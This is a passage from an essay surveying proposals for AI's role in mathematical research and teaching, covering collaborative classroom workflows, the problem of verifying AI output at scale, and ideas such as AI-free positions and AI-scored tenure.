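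2. The teacher asks an AI system to respond to the notes.
3. The students divide up the response, check it and discuss it together.
4. The group writes the resulting ideas into a shared document and keeps revising it, with comments from one another, the teacher and AI.

The group talks before it consults the AI system, so its own ideas come first. Etingof and Gerovitch would measure success by both the mathematics produced and the growth of the participants, but they don't say how to weigh the two. A group that let AI do everything might produce more theorems but learn less.

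The laboratory can also check only a small part of what AI produces. A group that checked one manuscript a week would need almost 14 years to check the 722 that OpenAI released in October. *A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* concludes that requiring a person to approve every result does not scale, and that nobody yet knows which results a group can safely leave to its agents. The Leiden group's reliance on peer review has the same problem.

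Barak gives AI the widest role and offers the least detail. He thinks AI will be able to pose problems and build theories. He wants to preserve the custom by which researchers choose their own communities and universities largely trust those communities to judge the work. He believes that people can keep up even if they no longer follow every step of a proof, because AI can compress its findings into abstractions they can grasp. If he is wrong, the communities would be judging work they do not understand.

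He also discusses a stricter proposal by Weinreich, who wants mathematics departments to reserve some jobs for people who avoid AI and to value AI-free papers more highly. On Braverman's account, a department has every right to reward AI-free work. Barak objects that anyone who cares about applications cannot ignore discoveries made with AI.

Freedman (2026), in *Mathematicians*, would let AI help judge mathematicians' ideas. Freedman imagines a shared workspace in which mathematicians give their ideas to AI systems, which pass them on to others who could use them. The systems could then report how useful each person's ideas had been around the world, and departments could turn the reports into a score for tenure decisions. This would reward a good idea even if its inventor never wrote a paper. But somebody would have to define "useful" before the systems could measure it, and mathematicians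 who needed tenure would soon learn which ideas the systems tended to pass on and might tailor their work to match.
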